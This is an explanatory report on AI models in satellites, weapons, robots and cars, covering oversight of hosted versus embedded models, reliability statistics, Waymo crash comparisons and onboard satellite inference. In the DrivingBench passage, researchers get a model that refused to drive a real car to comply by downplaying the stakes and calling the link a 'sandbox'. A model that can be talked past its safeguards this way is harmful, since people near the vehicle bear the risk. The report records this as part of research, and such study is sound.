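# AI in satellites, defence systems and robots: how reliability, oversight and escalation risk differ from hosted deployment

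## Two questions about a deployed model: where it runs and what it can move

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs enormous amounts of text and images through the model, measures how far the output is from the wanted output, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this until the errors shrink. Using the finished model is called inference. The computer takes an input and uses the weights to calculate an output, usually text, without changing the weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and a powerful enough computer can do this without asking the developer.

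Most users rely on hosted deployment, in which the model runs on servers that its developer or the developer's cloud partner operates. Requests reach the model over a network through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program can call another. In embedded deployment, the model is part of equipment or a closed network, and someone other than the developer operates it. Satellites, classified military networks, vehicles and weapons now use the same general kinds of model as hosted services. The developer may see nothing of what an embedded model does, and the model's errors can move or destroy things.

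Where a model runs and whether it can move anything are separate questions, though people tend to mention them together. A model can move something if its output drives an actuator, a part that turns a signal into physical action, such as a motor, a thruster, a brake or a weapon release. For example, a model can drive an actuator from a distant server, or run inside a satellite without driving one.

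### What happens to a hosted request

A hosted request comes from an account, so the developer knows at least which customer sent it and can ban that customer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal. Classifiers, usually smaller models, then check the prompt, and later the answer, for forbidden content. Classifiers and monitoring are part of the safety stack, the layer that a developer runs around a model and can change without changing the model's weights.

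The exchange also leaves a record. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, responses and classifier results for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to look for abuse. Anthropic normally keeps API traffic for up to 30 days, with exceptions, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps data for at least 30 days because, according to its *Covered Models*, some misuse can be detected only across many requests. This minimum also applies when customers use those models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

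However, a company that hosts a model cannot always read its customers' requests. OpenAI exempts approved customers from content logging, but reserves the right to withdraw the exemption where it sees a severe risk. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a further arrangement, which OpenAI was then testing with early customers. Automated checks look for patterns across a customer's requests and report only the category and severity of a suspected problem, so OpenAI's staff do not see the text.

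The developer also decides which model answers requests. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. It may give two weeks for a preview version, and less if needed for safety or compliance. On 11 December 2026, it will stop accepting requests for GPT-5 and o3, two of its models from 2025. Some customers may be able to keep an old model longer by buying dedicated capacity, but the rest must switch to a successor and retest their products.

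Finally, the developer can switch the model off. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the only way to be sure of complying was to disable both models for every customer. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that global access to Fable 5 was back by 1 July. So the off switch on a hosted model works, and a government can force the developer to use it. The shutdown was a nuisance for someone drafting emails, but a machine that depended on Fable 5 to keep moving safely would have needed something else to take over that same day.

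### From the public service to the onboard model

The developer loses some of these powers with each step away from the public service. The table shows the usual arrangement for four forms of deployment, though contracts can change the details.

| Form of deployment | Who holds the weights | Who sees the inputs | Who can change the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hosted service | The developer or its cloud partner | The customer, and the developer within its retention rules | The developer | The developer, if need be under government order |
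| Dedicated government cloud | The developer or a cloud provider, depending on the contract | The government, and the developer as far as contract and security clearances allow | The developer, within the contract | The government and, within the contract, the developer |
| Air-gapped network (no connection to outside networks) | The network's operator or its contractor, as a delivered copy | The operator | The operator, by installing a new version | The operator |
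| Onboard model (computes on the machine itself) | The machine's operator, inside the machine | The operator, when the machine sends data back | The operator, by upload or in the workshop | The operator, if a link or a physical switch reaches it |

Contract terms matter most when a model runs in a government cloud. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work to the US defence department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only arrangement in which OpenAI runs its own safety stack, updates the classifiers and has security-cleared staff involved. Under this arrangement, OpenAI supplies no models for edge devices, meaning hardware that does its own computing in the field. This is one party's account of the contract, and it leaves open who physically holds the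 weights. If it is accurate, OpenAI keeps most of the powers it has over a public service.

The developer loses nearly all of them on an air-gapped network. Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that it cannot manipulate Claude once the Pentagon has it on classified networks, Newsday reported. In a parallel case, the government's lawyer did not dispute a similar claim, according to S&P Global, although the government said an audit was under way. Both sides had their own reasons for what they told the judges, but the claim fits how such networks work. They have no outside connection, so the developer can't retrieve logs or install updates unless the operator carries them out or in.

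An onboard model can be even harder to reach, because even its operator may have no link to it for long stretches. Boeing (2026) described a prototype that ran a language model on hardware built for spacecraft. Its engineers chose a lightweight open model, whose weights anyone can download from the developer, and tuned it for low power. The developer has no account to close or log to read, and very likely does not know the prototype exists.

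### What the output moves

A model outputs data, and whether that output moves anything depends on what people have connected to it. Combining what a model can move with where it runs gives four cases.

| | Output informs people | Output drives an actuator |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosted model** | A public chatbot such as ChatGPT | Claude planning drives for NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, December 2025 |
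| **Onboard model** | Boeing's prototype, which turns spacecraft data into summaries and alerts | AutoNav, Perseverance's own navigation system, which steers around obstacles |

Boeing's prototype reads streams of system data, whereas a camera satellite's model would describe images. Boeing expects that later versions could carry out limited, tested actions, which would move the prototype one cell to the right. AutoNav is an older kind of software than vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text or, in robots, in movements. It still belongs in its cell because it runs on the machine itself and controls its wheels. Drones that finish an attack after losing their radio link belong in the same cell.

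The Perseverance drives show how much can stand between a model's output and a motor. A signal took about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody could steer it live. For 28 years, human planners have studied images and terrain data, marked a route with waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent the plan for rovers to carry out. A drive can strand a rover, as in 2009, when the earlier rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never moved again.

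In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had Claude choose waypoints for the Perseverance rover on Mars. Claude used orbital photographs and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. Claude then joined ten-metre segments into a route, revised its draft and wrote the commands in the rover's special-purpose language. JPL ran the commands through a software replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres in two and a half hours on 10 December.

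NASA JPL describes the route as made without input from human route planners. Anthropic adds that ground-level photographs, which Claude had not received, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and the rover's drivers divided the route more finely there. Anthropic's account is probably the fuller one, because it had no obvious reason to invent a correction to its own product's work. The drivers could make that correction because the rover stood still until they sent the plan. Two successful drives with people checking the route are almost no evidence of how often Claude's routes would fail without them.

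Once the plan was on Mars, AutoNav handled obstacles between the waypoints. It relies only on images from the rover's cameras and cannot plan far ahead, but no person on Earth could have corrected it in time. A single drive therefore used software in two different ways, first to plan the waypoints and then to control the wheels between them.

Hosted models can also control a machine's movement much more directly. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) connected four general-purpose models to a real Toyota Corolla. The models ran through their vendors' ordinary applications on a laptop, and a phone hotspot linked the laptop to a small computer on the windscreen. Each model could request camera images, set steering and speed for a number of seconds, or stop. The task was to drive a 127-metre course between cones in a parking lot. The car kept moving on its last command while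 the model generated the next one. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, finished the course on its second attempt, reaching the end zone in 4 minutes and 44 seconds. The other ten attempts, including Astra's first, ended when the safety driver braked. Each model had only one trial of up to three linked attempts, so the ranking may not be reliable. But one finished course is enough to show that a model running outside the vehicle can drive it.

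The median time between a model's previous tool call and its next motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. With Astra, the car had typically rolled about 4 metres since the camera took the picture the command was based on. That is tolerable in a parking lot, but at 30 metres per second, a motorway speed, a car covers 147 metres in 4.9 seconds. Ramabadran and colleagues' figure includes the model's computing time as well as network delay, and a smaller computer in the car might well take longer to run the same model. Misreading the lane was a more common problem than delay. Eight of the eleven attempts failed at the first corner, where the models misread which side of a line of cones the lane was on, and a model running in the car would make the same mistake if its vision were no better.

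OpenAI says of its Pentagon agreement that a cloud deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons, because those would require edge deployment. That seems right for a weapon that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio. But *DrivingBench* suggests that running a model in the cloud does not by itself prevent it from controlling something slow with a dependable link. Prevention would then depend on the other protections OpenAI lists: its classifiers, its staff and the contract.

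Those protections depend on recognising what the model is connected to, which can be hard. During development, Ramabadran and colleagues found that Astra often refused to drive when their tools reported a physical vehicle. Telling it about the licensed driver and the ready brake only made it refuse sooner. It drove after they reduced what the tools reported about the stakes and called the connection a "sandbox". They did not run a controlled comparison of the wordings, so it is unclear which change mattered most. The car was real throughout, and the customer controlled how it was described to Astra.

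### Reliability, oversight and escalation

This report compares hosted and embedded use on reliability, oversight and escalation risk. Reliability is how consistently a system does its job under the conditions it will meet in use. Engineers state a machine's reliability as a failure rate per hour, mile or use, which is different from the share of test questions a model answers correctly.

Oversight is people's ability to see what a system is doing and to correct or stop it. Those people may be the developer, the operator or a regulator, and a form of deployment may prevent one of them from seeing what the system is doing while another still can.

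Escalation is a rise in the intensity or extent of a conflict. It is inadvertent when one side's deliberate act crosses a line it did not know the other side had drawn, and accidental when an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act causes it.

Reliability, oversight and escalation risk may each differ between hosted and embedded use because of the model's location, its actuator, or both. The off-diagonal cells of the table help separate the two causes because they cover hosted models that control an actuator and models running elsewhere that don't. If a hosted model that steers a vehicle is as hard to make reliable as an onboard one, the difficulty comes from the actuator, and moving the model back to a server will not fix it. If a model that only writes reports on an air-gapped network is as hard for its developer to supervise as one inside a drone, the difficulty comes from location.

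## How rarely a physical system may fail, and how that is shown

A model's accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, is a poor guide to a machine's failure rate, because the machine makes so many decisions in use. A camera system that classifies ten images a second with 99% accuracy makes about six errors a minute. Most are harmless, since the system usually classifies the next image correctly. The failure rate counts only errors that lead to an outcome engineers have defined beforehand as a failure, such as a collision.

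To turn accuracy into a failure rate, an engineer has to know how often each kind of situation comes up in use and how often a mistake in that situation leads to harm. A benchmark provides neither figure. It may contain as many pictures of school buses as of empty roads, and it usually leaves out faults in the machine, such as radiation damage to a satellite's computer.

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of finishing is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Finishing 99% of the time would require a success rate of 99.99% per step. These figures assume that steps fail independently and that the machine cannot recover from a failure. In practice, a robot that drops a cup can often pick it up again. Errors also cluster, as in the *DrivingBench* trials, where most attempts ended at the same corner. Clustering makes a run without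 errors more likely than 37%, but it also makes retrying after a failure less useful, because the cause is still there.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, has estimated how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. It measures the length of a task, usually in software, by how long skilled people take, then estimates the length that a model completes half the time (the 50% horizon) or four times in five (the 80% horizon). For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, METR's first estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. Cutting failures from a half to a fifth therefore meant tasks less than a tenth as long. A constant chance of failure per minute would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, which suggests that the gap between the two horizons was wider than compounding failures alone would explain. Even 80% would be far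 too low a success rate for a wheeled vehicle or robot. The estimates have wide margins of error, newer models do better, and none of the tasks involved a physical machine.

Robots controlled by vision-language models have a similar problem. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its π*0.6 model had success rates above 90% on most of the tasks it tested, including assembling boxes and making espresso. The company ran these tests itself, on tasks it had trained the model to do. At a 95% success rate, a robot that assembles 200 boxes a day leaves ten for somebody to fix, which a factory might accept. In *DrivingBench*, general-purpose models without task-specific training completed one attempt in eleven. The two results aren't comparable, but both are far below the success rates people expect of cars.

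### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a machine works *n* times in a row without failing. Its true failure rate is probably not zero, but the clean run does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If each trial has a chance *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run this long would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

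(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so **p ≈ 3/n**. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The real rate may be much lower, but 300 trials cannot show it. One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

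*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A car that matches this rate gets through any given mile without a death 99.9999989% of the time. To show that it is no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by the death rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

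| Failure rate to demonstrate | Use without a failure needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 failed task in 100 | about 300 tasks |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles (US drivers, 2013) | about 3.9 million miles |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (US drivers, 2013) | about 275 million miles |
| 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | about 3 billion flight hours |

The required distance depends heavily on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to about 64 million. But both distances assume that the car kills no one during the test. Measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, and a safer car would have to drive even further.

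*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists similar estimates of 30 billion miles from Mobileye and 5 billion from Volvo, each for a different degree of improvement over human drivers. It objects that all such models, including RAND's, rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That objection does not apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution. They used the normal approximation only for cases with more than 30 expected failures.

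Aviation's target is stricter still. Under US and European certification guidance for large airliners, any failure condition that could destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once per billion flight hours. Testing this directly would take 1,000 aircraft 342 years of continuous flight, so manufacturers instead measure the much higher failure rates of individual parts and combine them. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation is valid only if the channels are independent, and two copies of one neural network processing the same image are not. For software, the guidance prescribes how rigorously the developer must specify, review and test the code, rather than setting a failure probability.

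This arithmetic doesn't depend on where the model runs. A server that steers a car over a mobile network needs the same 275 million miles of testing as a computer inside the car. For a chatbot, 99% reliability can be enough because a person reads the answer and can ask again.

### The robotaxi record

Robotaxis are probably the best-measured case of AI software controlling a heavy machine around people. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo's software runs in the car, and remote staff can answer its requests for information. The software is built specifically for driving, so its record is weak evidence of how a general-purpose model would drive.

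By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, up from the 220.6 million it had reported three months earlier. At that pace, it would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about sixteen months. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver.

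Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding freeways, in the areas where it operates. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It counts every crash regardless of fault.

The result is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but a true average of more than nine would rarely produce so few crashes by chance, so the gap to 58 is too large to be luck.

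In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, released an independent check as a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It first had to account for uneven crash reporting. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, whereas human drivers often don't report real crashes.

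The researchers reduced 1,692 company reports to 977 separate incidents, then dropped those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, disregarding the vehicle's expensive sensors and company branding. About 22% met this standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver. The comparison excludes other companies' crashes because only Waymo publishes its mileage in enough detail.

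| | Waymo's own comparison | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Human comparison group | Drivers in the same areas, weighted towards the districts Waymo uses most | Drivers in the same urban areas, 222 billion miles |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.67 against 3.77, with any injury | 1.28 against 4.06, serious enough to report |
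| Difference | 82% fewer | 68% fewer (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) |

Both comparisons show fewer crashes for Waymo overall, with almost the same reduction in injury crashes. They differ more in San Francisco, where Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes against a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues find about 76% fewer against a human rate of 1.27. Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive and also corrects for unreported crashes. Waymo's choice is defensible, since crowded streets are more dangerous, but the choice of benchmark clearly affects the result. For all reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues find 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two Waymo crashes.

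Critics say Waymo's cars are being compared with a group that is too easy to beat. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that a new car full of sensors will look good beside a fleet with old cars and distracted drivers, and that the difference may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo cites some evidence against this, an insurance study over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. But the study is not independent, because the insurer Swiss Re carried it out with Waymo.

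Empty cars also complicate the comparison with human drivers. Nobody was in the robotaxi in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so fewer people could be injured. This cannot explain the whole gap between Waymo and human drivers, because the gap also appears in crashes without injuries. The researchers add that beating average human drivers does not make a system "safe", because that average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone.

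There is still little evidence on deaths. Zipper (2026) has a point on this measure in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Waymo says that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. Figures from Teoh and colleagues allow a rough check. Human drivers in their four urban areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. That is about twice the 2013 national death rate, in part because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car. At 2.2, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had been in exactly one, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be just below the human rate, but if it had been in two, the bound would be above it.

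Waymo has been in at least one fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off, according to a federal incident report described by a Tucson news site in *Data*. The robotaxi may have done nothing wrong, but a count that ignores fault still includes the crash. For a fair comparison, the count must ignore fault on both sides.

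A good average can also hide a specific fault. Waymo recalled its software in 2025 because its cars drove past stopped school buses, and in November 2026 NHTSA was investigating whether the fix had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Cars meet stopped school buses so rarely that this error would barely show in the injury rate until a child was hurt. According to Infobae, Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has made the related complaint that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents.

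### Why weapons are harder to test

Weapons rarely get close to 271 million miles of use in realistic conditions. To show that a weapon picks the wrong target in fewer than one engagement in 1,000, an army needs about 3,000 realistic engagements in a row without that error. Twenty flawless firings of an expensive missile would only show that the failure rate is below about 14%. Cheap drones ease the shortage of data because an army can fly thousands of them. However, a drone that strikes the wrong vehicle beyond radio range may leave no record, so the failure may not be counted.

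The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble later use, which is a deeper problem that more trials would not fix. Roads change, and Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Other drivers do not usually study a robotaxi to make it crash, but an enemy looks for the conditions in which a weapon performs worst and creates them on purpose. A commander can learn little about how the weapon will perform in those conditions from its average failure rate on a test range.

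In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how US Marines spent six days walking around in front of an experimental detection system so that its engineers could train it to recognise people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it unnoticed, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. Six more days of the same training would have improved the system's accuracy on walking Marines but would not have helped it detect Marines hidden under a box.

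The critics are right that no army can give an autonomous weapon one failure rate that will hold throughout a war. But engineers can test parts such as a motor or a fuse thousands of times, and a weapon that only engages missiles approaching a ship on the open sea encounters fewer unexpected situations than one that hunts vehicles in a town. Armed forces can fairly reply that nobody has measured the failure rate of a frightened soldier at night either. That reply is weaker when weapons act faster or in greater numbers than soldiers do, because the same error rate per decision then produces more errors per hour.

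### Simulation, staged use and safety cases

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone and would need other methods. Simulation is the obvious candidate. Waymo reports that it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

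This is useful evidence that the software does not repeat the human errors behind those crashes, but it does not reveal errors that only the software makes. A simulated street includes a stopped school bus only if somebody thought to add one, and the simulated sensors and road users have to behave like real ones. The gap between simulation and reality is wider for weapons, because the simulated enemy does what the programmers imagined. An opposing team that chooses its own tactics and is rewarded for winning, like the Marines, will probably find more errors, though a real enemy may still act differently.

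Staged fielding means starting with a few machines in easy conditions and expanding as the record grows. Waymo drove about 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, and added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. The early stages can settle some questions. About 3.9 million miles without an injury would show an injury rate below that of human drivers, though showing the same for deaths would take far more miles.

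Starting small relies on early failures being mild enough to survive and visible enough to learn from. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ended its driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Starting small had limited the number of Cruise cars on the road but not the harm that a single car could do.

Staged fielding also requires data from the field, and how easily the developer gets it depends on where the model runs. A developer that hosts a model can try a new version on a small share of requests and read the results the same day, as far as its data retention rules allow. When a model runs on a closed military network, the developer learns of a failure only if the operator reports it. An army can still run its own stages, from test range to exercise to limited use. But peacetime stages contain no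 real enemy, so conditions change most when fighting starts, which is the worst time for a failure.

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It brings together the different kinds of evidence and supports each claim. Waymo says it breaks down the possible hazards, sets a criterion for each and checks the evidence before its cars drive without a human driver, then uses crash statistics as a check afterwards. That order makes sense because the 271.3 million miles come from many software versions, and a new release starts with no miles of its own. A fault in a new release could also reach every car at once.

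The list of hazards is the weakest part of a safety case, because nobody collects evidence about a danger that is not on it. A developer that writes its own safety case also has a reason to keep the list short. Outside reviewers help, and Waymo says its process includes independent analysis. The school bus recall suggests that even a careful process can miss hazards, or at least that listing a hazard does not guarantee a working fix.

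For a weapon, a safety case can be less misleading than a single failure rate because it can state the conditions under which the evidence holds, such as the types of target, terrain and jamming. It can also require the operator to stop using the weapon outside those conditions. But someone has to notice that the conditions have changed, and the first sign may be that the weapon has already hit the wrong target.

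## Running a model on a satellite

A satellite operator knows years in advance most of the conditions an onboard model will face. The satellite has little power, no air to carry heat away, constant radiation and a radio link that works for only minutes at a time. The brief radio contact is the main reason to run a model in orbit, and the other three conditions make it difficult.

### Nine minutes over a ground station

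A satellite 500 km up circles the Earth in 5,677 seconds, or just under 95 minutes. This period is 2π√(a³/μ), where *a* is the satellite's distance from the Earth's centre, about 6,878 km, and μ is the Earth's gravitational parameter, 398,600 km³/s². The satellite is above a ground station's horizon for at most 44 of the 360 degrees of its circuit, or about eleven and a half minutes. Radio links are poor near the horizon, so a station that uses the link only when the satellite is at least five degrees up has about nine minutes. Most passes are shorter because the satellite does not fly directly overhead. The Earth also turns underneath the orbit, so most of the fifteen daily circuits miss a typical station.

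Suppose a satellite passes over a ground station four times a day, for an average of seven minutes each time, and the link carries 100 megabits per second. The satellite can then send down 21 gigabytes a day, or 21 full-resolution scenes if each takes up a gigabyte.

Larger missions have faster links and more ground stations, but their larger cameras also produce more data. According to *OrbitChain* (2025), a Sentinel-2 satellite, part of Europe's Earth observation programme, generates about 2.7 terabytes a day, but its five ground stations can receive only 1 terabyte of that, which delays some data by up to 30 days. At those rates the backlog would grow by 1.7 terabytes every day and never clear, so the 2.7-terabyte figure probably counts data before compression. Even a delay of a few days leaves a wildfire image of little use to a fire service.

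A satellite that runs a model on board can transmit the model's results instead of full images. *A Generic On-Board AI Processing Chain for Earth Observation* (2026) describes satellites that transmit only detections, outlines and selected regions. For aircraft spotting, *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites* (2026) proposes replacing gigabytes of images with a few kilobytes of coordinates, confidence levels and times. It also claims that this cuts the delay before a decision from hours or days to fractions of a second. That is true only for decisions made on board, because a message to the ground must still wait until the satellite reaches its next ground station, unless another satellite can relay it.

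### Power, heat and interrupted work

Many small satellites have only tens of watts to share between the radio, camera, steering and computer. A satellite at an altitude of 500 km can spend up to 36 minutes of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, running on its battery. Satlyt, which makes software for onboard computers, measured the power used by a compressed version of Gemma 4 E2B, one of Google's small open models. Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma* reports that running the model raised a processor's power use from about 4 to 11 watts. Over 36 minutes, the increase would use about 4.5 watt-hours, or 11% of a 40 watt-hour battery.

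Nearly all of that power turns into heat. A fan can cool a chip on the ground, but in a vacuum the heat has to travel through the satellite's structure to a surface that radiates it into space. Satlyt's processor warmed by only 3 to 5°C in a ground test, where air may have helped cool it. *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger rise in orbit, where running a vision-language model heated the computer's enclosure from 45°C to 55°C in 48 seconds, at which point the satellite cut the computer's power.

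On Huang and colleagues' two satellites, a typical job took three minutes and covered eight images. If the power always goes off after 48 seconds, each run stops about a quarter of the way through, and a model that has to start again each time will never finish. Besides heat, power may be cut because the satellite needs it for a transmitter, or the satellite's fault protection may reboot the computer. In the worst telemetry the team examined, these reboots happened once a minute.

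OrbitWeaver saves unfinished work to permanent storage, but saving takes time. A vision-language model encodes the image, processes the whole prompt, and then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each stage builds up intermediate results in memory that a power cut erases. Saving all of these after every token would more than double the time the answer takes, while saving only the tokens would mean over 50 seconds of recalculation after a restart. OrbitWeaver therefore saves after each layer of the model during image encoding, in larger blocks during prompt processing, and once every several tokens during the answer. In tests with recorded interruptions on the same types of computer, it finished jobs up to 4.07 times as fast as the alternatives. It then ran for 72 hours on the two satellites and resumed its work after repeated shutdowns.

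### Making the model smaller

The memory needed for a model's weights is roughly the number of weights times the bits used for each. Quantisation reduces it by using fewer bits per weight. Gemma 3n, with about 3.8 billion weights, needs 7.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.9 at 4 bits. *Payload Operation Using On-Board Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that a quantised Gemma 3n on a satellite payload computer processed an image in under two seconds using about 15 watts. The images came from orbit, but there is no claim in the abstract that the model ran there.

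Another method, distillation, trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025), in *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, applied it to Prithvi, an open model that NASA and IBM trained on satellite images and that others can adapt to many tasks. They reduced the model from 1.2 gigabytes to 73 megabytes. Over an uplink of one megabit per second, the original would take about 160 minutes to send, or about 18 passes of nine minutes each. The small version would need slightly more than one pass.

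The compressed model performed about as well as the original on five tasks, including ones involving floods and landslides. Reducing its precision from 32 to 16 bits lowered its accuracy at spotting cloudy image tiles only from 97.22% to 97.10%.

Changing the camera reduced the cloud detector's accuracy far more. Du and colleagues had first trained the detector on images from Sentinel-2, which shows details 10 to 20 metres across. On images from Kanyini, an Australian satellite with a resolution of 75 metres, its accuracy fell to about 40%, worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Accuracy recovered to 97% after they retrained the small final part of the model on labelled Kanyini images. Flood detection improved slightly on the new camera without retraining, so a developer cannot easily predict which tasks will lose accuracy.

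Retraining a model after launch depends on the same short link, because the operator has to download images, have people label them, retrain the model and send up the new weights. *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* (Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) says that operators often leave models frozen at launch even though conditions in orbit change, and it describes an experiment that adapted a model aboard the satellite. A general model such as Prithvi is also easier to update because, according to NASA, a new task requires only a small extra component and most of the model can stay unchanged.

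### When radiation changes a weight

Charged particles in space can pass through a chip and flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The harm depends on which bit flips and how the number containing it is stored.

A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction. The exponent field *E* multiplies the rest of the number by 2^(E − 127). For a weight of 0.5, *E* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first bit makes *E* 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. In the 16-bit format that Du and colleagues used, the same kind of flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. Flipping the last fraction bit in the 32-bit format changes 0.5 by only about 0.00000006.

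If the values of an 8-bit integer, from −128 to 127, represent weights from −1 to just under 1, then 64 represents 0.5. Flipping the top bit turns 64 into −64, so the weight becomes −0.5. This change is half the range, the largest that a single flip in the integer can cause. But many quantised models also store a floating-point scale for each group of weights, and a flip in the scale can distort the whole group.

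An error that makes a weight enormous may be less dangerous than one that leaves it looking plausible. A weight of 10^38 usually makes the calculation overflow, which software can check for. A weight that changes from 0.5 to −0.5 usually has no visible effect, but if it does change an answer, the answer still looks normal. An error in a weight also affects every later image until the computer reloads the weights, whereas a bit flip in an intermediate result affects only one answer. *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google's ground tests suggested radiation matters less for running models than for training them. This is plausible because training can build an error into the weights.

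Engineers have several defences, each for a different fault. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each block of data, commonly 8 for every 64, which let it repair one flipped bit in that block or detect two. The computer also has to read through its memory regularly to repair the first flip before a second hits the same block. Error-correcting memory cannot catch a mistake the processor makes during a calculation.

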